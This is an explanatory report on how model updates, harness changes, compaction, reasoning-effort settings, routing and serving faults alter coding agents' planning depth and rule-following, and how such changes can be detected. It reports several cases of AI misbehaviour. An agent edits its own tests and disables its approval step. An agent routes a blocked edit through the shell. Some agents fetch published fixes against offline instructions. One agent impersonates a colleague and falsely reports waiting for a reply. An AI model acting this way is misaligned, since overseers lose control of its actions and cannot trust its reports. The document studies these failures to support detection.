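# How updates, patches and resets change the planning and priorities of deployed AI systems, and how to detect it

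## What updates, patches and resets change in an AI system

Developers keep changing AI systems after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, alter how much it reasons before it acts and replace the software that runs it. Any of these changes can affect how far ahead the system plans and which instruction it follows when two conflict, whether or not the developer intended that. The effect is easiest to see in agents, which are AI models that work in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next one. Most measurements of the effect come from agents that write and repair software, and these results may not apply to other kinds of system.

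An update is any change to a deployed system's model, its serving software (the programs that run the model on the developer's computers) or its harness (the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, settings and history). A patch is a small update meant to correct or adjust one thing. A reset removes some or all of the history a running agent can see, and it can happen in the middle of a job without a new release. A regression is a change after which a system does worse at something it did before. A newer model can have a higher average score than the older one and still do worse on some tasks, which *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes as "negative flips".

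Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its invoicing program, which shows wrong totals on invoices in foreign currencies. The program has several thousand files, and the job will take several hours. The agent must not touch a folder named "ledger", because another team maintains it.

### The parts of the agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and splits the harness into six jobs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight, and separates the sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach, from the permissions, which determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking. There is no agreed division yet, but seven parts are enough for the invoicing repair: the weights, the serving software, the reasoning setting, the system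 prompt, the tools, the visible history and the stored memory.

Training fixes the weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. They contain general skills and habits, such as whether the agent tends to run the tests before an edit or only after it, but nothing about this company's invoices or its ledger folder. The serving software runs the weights. *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists components of this software, including a request router, safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. The reasoning effort setting influences how much the model reasons before it acts.

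The system prompt is standing text that the harness places before the conversation. In the harness of *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), it combines a persona, memory from earlier sessions, guidance for each tool, facts about the computer, rules of behaviour and descriptions of special skills. Tools let the agent read, search and edit files and run commands. The agent's visible history is everything it has read, written and seen in the current job that fits into the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once.

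Stored memory sits in files until the harness loads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with no conversation history. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it then loads CLAUDE.md, a file where people write lasting instructions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own saved notes.

So the company can put the ledger rule in the opening message, as part of the visible history, or in the CLAUDE.md file, as part of stored memory. Either way, the rule is only text. Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need a hard block to use a hook, a small program that the harness runs before an action and that can refuse it. Without a hook or a similar barrier, the folder stays untouched only if the rule is in the model's context when it acts and the model gives it enough weight.

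### How the repair runs

Anthropic's guide describes the loop as three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a similar loop at the core of Codex, the company's competing product.

In the invoicing job, the agent starts by running the test suite. It reads the error messages, searches for the code that converts currencies, and reads those files along with the files that call them. It concludes that the program rounds every amount twice and plans to remove one of the two rounding steps from a shared helper file. It edits the helper, runs the tests again and finds two still failing. Three hours have now passed. The shortest way to make them pass is to change one line in the ledger folder.

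In a good run, the agent takes a longer route through permitted code or stops and asks. Before finishing, it lists every file it has changed, confirms that none are in the ledger folder, and runs the full test suite again. The job's trajectory is the ordered record of these actions and their results.

### Which part each change alters

| Event | Part that changes | Possible effect on the invoicing repair |
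|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weights | Different habits of reading, testing and following rules, in every job |
| Patch to the standing instructions | System prompt | A new line about brevity or speed now applies at every step |
| New default for reasoning effort | Reasoning setting | The agent reads fewer files before its first edit, or more |
| New harness release | Tools, prompt and settings, often together | The edit tool works differently and a default has moved |
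| Change on the developer's servers | Serving software | The same weights produce somewhat different actions |
| Compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier history | Visible history | The ledger rule may drop out if it stood only in the opening message |
| New session | Visible history, all of it | The agent knows only what the harness reloads and what it reads afresh |

These events rarely happen one at a time. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, a 2026 experiment on files like CLAUDE.md, compared Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered with a clarifying question instead of code in 38 of 150 trials, but it also required a newer version of the Claude Code program, which switched on adaptive thinking by default. The paper therefore does not attribute the Opus 4.7 results to the model alone.

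The effect of changing a harness seems to vary greatly. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile programming tasks in one harness and six in another, though these counts are small and the harnesses were rival products, not successive versions of the same one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found little difference when it ran the newer Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The model passed 34 of 45 hard tasks, within one task of its results in the control runs. The old release did not have extended thinking on by default, and the model produced no separate reasoning. A sample of 45 tasks would miss a moderate decline, but the result is evidence against the assumption that every harness update changes what an agent can finish.

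An agent can also alter its own harness while it works. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sequence in which an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, gives a new tool write access and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit looks minor, but together they leave the agent with weaker checks and wider powers than it had at the start, even though the developer has released no update.

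### Planning depth and priorities

Planning depth is how much a system investigates, looks ahead and checks before and after it acts, as inferred from its behaviour. In the invoicing job, an observer can count the files the agent reads before its first edit and see whether it looks for callers of the helper, inspects its changes and reruns the tests at the end.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, show that such counts can distinguish agents that succeed about equally often. They sorted the actions in 143,209 trajectories into types such as searching, reading, editing and testing. Then they compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of working style, while separate runs of the same agent differed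 that much in only 6.4% of comparisons.

Changing the reasoning effort setting changes these counts even when the weights stay the same. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 31.3 actions per task at the lowest setting tested and 54.4 at the highest. It inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. In the invoicing repair, that inspection is the step most likely to catch a stray edit in the ledger folder.

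Action counts can mislead when the model changes. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions on the benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, but the newer model made most of its edits through short scripts, and one script can do the work of several separate edits. Someone who looked only at the number of actions might wrongly report a collapse in planning.

A system's priorities are what it favours when goals, rules or instructions conflict, so they can be inferred only from its choices in those conflicts. If no fix involves the ledger folder, the fact that the agent left it alone is not evidence of how it ranks the rule against editing that folder. Its choice in the third hour is better evidence, because by then a forbidden one-line edit would make the last two tests pass. An observer also has to check that the rule was still in the history the agent could see. An agent that breaks a rule it can no longer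 see has lost information, and its priorities may be the same as on the first day.

Developers also publish the priorities they intend their models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions in descending order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company placed Root above System in September 2025; the two had previously been equal. Only a given model's choices can show whether it follows this order.

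An update can shift an agent's behavior in different directions. The agent may start editing the ledger folder because that is quickest. Or it may follow every instruction but, when an edit is blocked, try the same change through a shell command. The people who set up the block may not have planned for that much persistence.

### Why the written reasoning does not settle it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but it is hard to judge planning depth and priorities from that text because it can leave out what influenced the answer. In a common experiment, researchers slip a hint at an answer into the prompt, see the model adopt the hinted answer and then search its written reasoning for any mention of the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), in its review of such work, reports that reasoning models disclose their use of the hint in less than 20% of cases.

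*Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes another kind of mismatch, in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in its text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may also keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. A long written plan for the invoicing repair could therefore overstate how much planning shaped the edits, and a short one could understate it.

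The agent's written reasoning still has some value. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A repair that takes several hours and has many intermediate results to keep track of is probably such a task, at least in part. But *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work in which faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An update may therefore change both the agent's decisions and how closely the text tracks them, which makes it harder to compare the agent before and after. The written reasoning can suggest where to look for a change, but the evidence has to come from the trajectory.

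### Four causes of the same complaint

Suppose the agent handles a bug well on Monday. On Thursday it reads two files, starts editing and changes a line in the ledger folder. The company's programmers say the model has got worse. At least four things could have happened, and in each case the product's name and version number may be the same on both days.

The developer may have deployed new weights, in which case a rerun of Monday's job with the same instructions and settings would tend to show the new habits from the start. A product's name can stay the same when its weights change. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini and rolled it back less than a week later, all under the same name. Its announcement *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* also describes an updated model under an existing name. Anthropic, by contrast, promises that each of its full model identifiers refers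 to one fixed set of weights, though some of its older models also have short aliases that move to the newest dated snapshot.

A system's behaviour can also change because a setting has changed while the weights have stayed the same. Restoring the old setting should then restore the old behaviour. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two of its levels. It also shortened a third by accident, and restored that one on 4 February. The model's name stayed the same throughout.

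A third possibility is that the system lost part of its history. Thursday's job had been running for five hours when the harness compacted the conversation, and the summary left out the rule about the ledger folder. A rerun from the beginning would go well, at least until the next compaction. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which a summary turned an edit meant for one file into an instruction to make that edit everywhere. Pinning the exact model identifier doesn't prevent this, because the model hasn't changed. The rule's location matters more, since Claude Code reloads most of its startup content after a compaction but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

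The last possibility is that the work got harder while the system stayed the same. Monday's bug sat in one file, far from the ledger folder, while Thursday's ran through four modules, with the forbidden line on the shortest path to a fix. People tend to give an agent bigger jobs once it has done well on small ones, so the task mix can drift without anyone deciding to change it. A run of easy bugs can mislead in the opposite direction, because they need little reading and make planning look shallow. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge a version of this problem in their own data, where differences in the task mix may have helped them recognise agents by working style across separate sets of programs.

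Chishti and colleagues point out that a customer who sees changed behaviour usually cannot tell whether it comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness in the output. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance could explain it just as well.

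Gertler and colleagues want each run to leave a record of its starting configuration, every material change and its final state. That record would at least show the company whether a setting or the harness changed between Monday and Thursday. They reviewed Claude Code's public documentation and found that Claude Code keeps no dedicated record of any of the three, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

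## Why a small change per step matters more in long tasks

After Thursday's bad repair, the company might test the agent on a few small bugs to see whether it has got worse. The agent could pass nearly all of these tests even if it had become much less likely to finish a job that takes several hours, because a slightly higher chance of error at each step matters little over five steps but a lot over a hundred.

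### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, and one wrong step ruins it. The agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, so it finishes the task with probability p^n. It finishes half the time when p^n = 0.5, which gives a task length of n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If an update lowers p from 0.995 to 0.99, the agent makes one error in 100 steps instead of one in 200. The length of task it completes half the time falls from about 138 steps to 69.

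| Steps in the task | Success at p = 0.995 | Success at p = 0.99 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 95.1% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 90.5% | 81.8% | 8.7 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| 138 | 50.1% | 25.0% | 25.1 |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 7.5 |

In 200 runs of the five-step task, the company should expect about five failures before the update and ten after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 200 runs of the 100-step task, it should expect about 79 failures before and 127 after. Tests can also be too long to show the difference, since both versions fail almost every 500-step task. The update lowers the completion rate most on tasks that the old version completed about half the time.

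*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula to show that once step accuracy is high, a small gain greatly lengthens the tasks a model can finish. By the same formula, a small regression greatly shortens them. But the formula holds only if step accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself, and real agents depart from all three conditions.

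### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were given the knowledge and the plan, and only had to execute the plan, without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

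Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect the team called self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. An update that reduces reasoning might therefore add errors and might also let old errors cause new ones. However, the experiment did not test an update, and its task, keeping a running total, is much simpler than repairing software.

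The team also gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If the formula held, those lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that a short test could not realistically detect.

Errors are also more likely after other errors in more realistic work. In the software engineering runs of *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 40.4% of the steps that came right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that came after a correct one. Some of that gap probably reflects hard tasks, which produce several errors in a row whether or not one causes the next.

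### When the agent repairs its errors

An agent that notices its mistakes can finish a long task even if many steps go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) illustrates this with a calculation in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 0.05 probability of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs anything, and about 60% do if a contaminated run has a 0.25 probability of becoming clean again at each step.

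These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a kind of regression that the simple formula leaves out. Halving r to 0.125 would lower survival to just under 50%, even though the agent would introduce errors no more often than before. If an update made the invoicing agent skip its closing checks, the finished repairs would get worse even if each edit were as good as before.

Current agents seem to repair errors mainly when something alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. Many mistakes produce no such message for a long time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined failures of agents that operate ordinary computer applications. In 60% of the cases where the error became evident at all, the evidence first appeared at the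 final step. A stray edit in the ledger folder would be a mistake of this kind, because all the tests could still pass.

### When one early decision settles the result

The formula gives every step the same weight, but the agent's diagnosis of the invoicing bug matters more than most of its edits. If it wrongly concludes that the program rounds every amount twice, it can carry out the rest of its plan perfectly and still deliver a bad repair. Suppose it gets the diagnosis right 70% of the time and hardly ever errs afterwards. It will succeed about 70% of the time whether the remaining work takes 50 steps or 500. An update that lowered the 70% to 50% would reduce the success rate by about the same amount at both lengths. Short tests could reveal that loss only if they required similarly difficult diagnoses, which small bugs seldom do.

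Wang and colleagues looked for where the fault began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how often agents rescue a run that starts badly.

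They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Counting the errors in those 81 turns would do little to explain why the run failed.

### When errors cluster

Errors can also concentrate in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 0.98 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.99, for which the formula gives a completion rate of 36.6% on 100-step tasks. The agent actually completes 56.6% of them, because all the failures fall in the same half.

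*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in simulated web services, and on each subtask alone. The formula, which multiplies the success rates of the separate subtasks, predicted that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4%. They still did worse on these long chains than on single subtasks, of which they passed 92.9%.

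Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs on the longest chains made a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so p^n may count steps that the agent never took. The comparison also covers only nine simulated environments. It is good evidence against using p^n to predict a real agent's success rate, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap comes from clustered errors.

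The failures were also concentrated. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on these chains, the agent brought the service into the correct final state but then submitted an answer that the grader rejected, and 167 of those runs came from two of the nine environments. A long task is more likely to include a kind of step the agent handles badly, so an update that makes the agent worse at one common kind of step could do more harm than one that makes it slightly worse at every step.

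### From steps to hours

Agents do different amounts of work per step, which makes steps an awkward unit for comparing them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person.

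Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied the step formula to these data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate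 would imply.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, k, that sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-rate model. However, the Weibull curve fits the data only about as well as METR's own curve, and Hamilton warns that the data do not separate a task's length from its difficulty.

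That confusion may explain the whole decline. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are much harder, the hard ones account for most of the early failures. The tasks that remain are easier, so the pooled failure rate appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the differences between tasks are large. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third.

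*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve alone cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Zhao therefore used repeated runs, comparing the chance that one run of a task succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate, and for the five strongest models in METR's older data the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, the evidence for a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones once length is accounted for.

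How much damage an update does depends on how the failure rate changes during a task, which is described by k. If an update doubles the failure rate throughout every task, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k). With k at 1, it halves, as in the step formula. At 0.6, the typical value in Hamilton's fits, it would shrink by more than two thirds, and at about 1.9, which corresponds to Zhao's median estimate for the strongest models in the newer data, by about 30%. The usual warning that doubling the error rate halves the length of task an agent can finish is therefore only a rough guide.

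### Why METR's horizon is a poor alarm

METR cannot reliably measure whether an update has sharply reduced the time horizon of the strongest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. If an update cut a model's true horizon from 40 hours to 20, both values would lie in the unreliable range.

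Even below 16 hours, the estimates are rough. METR (2026) reports in a March analysis of its own methods that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions, which is as large as the halving in the step example. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' estimates share some errors. But METR (2026) says in a January note on the measure's limitations that there is little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

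A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when the model improves. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures. An update that only fixed errors on short tasks could therefore look like a regression on long ones.

METR's evaluations are also too slow and too selective to give prompt warning of changes. Each one usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. After its May update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time-horizon estimate. METR also chooses the harness for each evaluation, so the published figure won't reflect a later patch to a product's system prompt or default reasoning effort unless METR tests the product again.

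## Changes to reasoning settings, instructions and serving

A developer can make an agent read fewer files, check less or stop early without retraining the model or removing anything from the agent's history. The developer may change how much the model reasons, its standing instructions, which of several models answers, how long one response may be, or how the servers turn the model's probabilities into text. In the invoicing repair, the agent could still see the rule about the ledger folder on Thursday but work quite differently from how it worked on Monday.

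### Reasoning effort

Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels: low, medium, high and xhigh. The agent attempted the same 110 Python repair tasks twice at each level, producing 880 trajectories. The table gives averages for three of the levels. The agent inspects the workspace by using Git, which records changes to the code, to check its own edits.

| Measure | Low | Medium | xhigh |
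|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Searches and file reads | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| File edits | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Share of runs that inspected the workspace after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

The agent averaged 39.8 actions at the high level, 8.5 more than at low and 14.6 fewer than at xhigh. Lowering the default one level from xhigh would therefore remove more of this agent's actions than lowering it two levels from high.

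More than half of the extra actions at xhigh, compared with low effort, were searches and reads. The number of test runs hardly changed, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.8 fewer to 2.3 more. At low effort, the invoicing agent would probably still run its tests, but it would read less code before the edit and seldom review its changes afterwards. The extra actions at xhigh do not seem aimless, because the agent took about as many actions after its last successful edit or passing test at xhigh (5.6) as at low (6.1), although that comparison is imprecise.

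GPT-5.5 responded similarly, going from 24.2 actions at medium to 43.4 at xhigh in a generic harness. All these counts are approximate because a rule-based program sorted the actions into types, and it matched the consensus of six AI models on the main type in 82.4% of a sample. Badertdinov and Golubev did not report how many tasks Opus 4.8 solved at each level, so their experiment cannot show whether the lighter process gave worse repairs.

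### Much less reasoning, similar results

*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a test of Claude Opus 5 in a year-old Claude Code release, without separate reasoning. The model passed 34 of 45 tasks, compared with 36, 35 and 35 in three control runs of a current release. It produced a median of 3,351 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 12,777 to 15,984 in the controls. The median task took 26 steps instead of 32 to 39, and the average cost was $0.73 instead of at least $1.51.

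Although the totals were similar, 12 of 135 task outcomes differed across the three comparisons with the controls. The totals imply that the old release lost eight successes and gained four. The control runs differed from one another in 6 of 135 outcomes.

In one run from the same series, the agent had no shell and so could not run any tests. It also passed 34 tasks, but wrote a median of 10,031 tokens of reasoning, about twice as many as in the controls. Opus 5 may have made up for the missing tests by reasoning more. A count of test runs would have dropped to zero, although the pass rate barely changed.

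The two studies show that a large change in process can come with little or no visible change in outcome. They don't show that the extra reading and checking is useless. One study changed the effort level of Opus 4.8, and the other ran Opus 5 without separate reasoning, on different tasks. The outcome test was also small. At the usual rate of disagreement between harnesses, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. And the benchmark's tests check whether the bug is gone, so a needless edit in another folder doesn't lower the agent's score unless it breaks one of those tests. Inspection that catches a stray change to the ledger would therefore not raise the score.

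Switching reasoning off can raise or lower the number of actions a system takes, depending on the model and the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also switched reasoning off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much weaker model on these tasks. In Claude Code, the model's median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126 and its pass rate stayed about the same. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a shell, the number of steps fell slightly and the model passed 18 of 90 runs instead of 28. A later section considers changes in action counts as an alarm.

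### The same setting with a different amount of reasoning

A provider can change how much a model reasons at a given level without renaming the level. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light levels because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally shortened thinking time for 25 days at Extended, the level for people who want more reasoning. On 3 February, it made a further small cut to Standard. OpenAI reported all of these changes in one release notes entry dated 4 February, where it added that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time based on experiments.

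The entry doesn't give the sizes of the cuts. Most ChatGPT conversations are also far shorter than an agent's job, so the case is weak evidence about how such a cut affects planning.

With adaptive reasoning, how much the model reasons varies even when the developer changes nothing. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model decides whether and how much to reason on each request, using the effort level as guidance. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also offers Claude, and its guide *Adaptive thinking* says that the model almost always reasons at the default effort level, high. At lower levels, it may skip reasoning on problems that look simple. The model can also reason between tool calls, so it makes this choice many times during a long job.

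In the invoicing repair, the model might reason at length about the failing tests and then make a one-line edit without reasoning because the edit looks routine. If that line is in the ledger folder, the model has skipped reasoning where it mattered most. This possible failure is inferred from the mechanism and should be rare at the default level.

Upgrading a model can also force a change in its reasoning settings. AWS lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview as supporting only adaptive reasoning, and they reject requests that set a fixed reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 accept only a fixed budget. A company that moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and uses reasoning in both therefore changes the weights and the reasoning setting together, and cannot test the new weights with a fixed budget. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accept both settings, so a company could use either model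 to compare the settings on the same weights.

### Standing instructions

The system prompt can also change how much a model reasons. Anthropic lists system prompt guidance among the ways to steer how often and how deeply Claude reasons. An instruction to keep replies short might therefore also reduce the reasoning behind them, even if the effort setting stays the same. In spring 2026, Anthropic changed both the default effort and the prompt of Claude Code, which a later section covers in detail.

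These instructions are long and change often. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions with every step, against about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. It also cites Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who found that popular harnesses are released more than twice a day. When the researchers ran 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model, token use nearly doubled but scores did not improve significantly.

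Models also differ in how far they follow written instructions. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, agents were instructed in the prompt to work offline, but they still had network access. Agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 runs, and in all but two of those they then edited a file. Agents built on Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445. The team discarded the results and blocked network access. When a company replaces a model but keeps its prompt, the prompt may not restrain the new model to the same degree.

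### Which model answers

A product can also keep its name and prompt while a different model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes the version of GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include how often users switch models by hand, so its choices can change while the weights of both models stay the same.

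On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router, or "autoswitcher", had failed during the launch the day before. In the post, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), he said the failure lasted "a chunk of the day" and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that some queries had not reached the reasoning model and that users were posting examples of GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

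The fault probably does not explain all of those complaints. Axios noted that the fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, so some of the mistakes may have come from a router working as designed. The reasoning model was as capable as before, but fewer questions reached it. Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", which governs when a question goes to the reasoning model, and promised to show users more clearly which model had answered. Paying users could avoid the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking.

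OpenAI also uses routing to manage demand. It says that since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking get answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they cannot choose from the menu. In November 2025, it introduced a more visible switch in Codex, its coding agent, which offers users a smaller model once they have used 90% of a five-hour allowance. In a long repair, either switch would tend to come late, when the agent should be listing its changed files and running the full test suite. The smaller model would receive the whole history and the ledger rule but might handle them worse.

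### Responses cut off at a limit

Harnesses and model providers limit the length of each response, and reasoning counts towards that limit. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode, an open-source harness, than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode capped each response at 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue after a response was cut off. Of 447 runs, 34 ended when a response hit the cap. The agent failed the task in 33 of those 34 runs, and in 32 of them it had not changed any files.

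These runs lasted a median of 11 steps before the cap stopped the model in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning. An observer who saw only the actions would probably conclude that the agent had given up without much planning. A developer who raises the effort setting without raising the cap might cause more such failures.

Claude Code's responses hit its own limit in 52 runs on the same tasks, but the harness prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. If a later release of any harness added or removed such a prompt, the model would seem to have become more or less persistent.

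The cap may have caused OpenCode's deficit, but the evidence is not conclusive. The deficit shrank to between 3 and 5 points when the researchers excluded tasks where a run had reached a limit or failed for technical reasons. They then reran 73 affected tasks twice with each of two caps. Raising the cap to 131,000 tokens increased the passes from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, but chance could explain the difference. Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode made no detectable difference, but few of the reruns hit the cap, so the prompt was seldom used. The cap affects only responses that reach it, and mini-SWE-agent's longest response was about 13,000 tokens.

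### Faults in the serving software

Serving faults can degrade a model's answers even when the weights, prompt and settings are as the developer intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The earliest began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

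For an agent, the share of affected requests is a poor guide to the damage. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, a job of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. With sticky routing, some jobs are unaffected and others get a long series of degraded responses. The company might see one repair go badly from the second hour onwards while its other repairs ran normally.

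Another fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A coding agent has a fair chance of recovering from a syntax error, because the program fails to run and produces an error message, but a response from a wrongly configured server may contain a worse decision without any error message.

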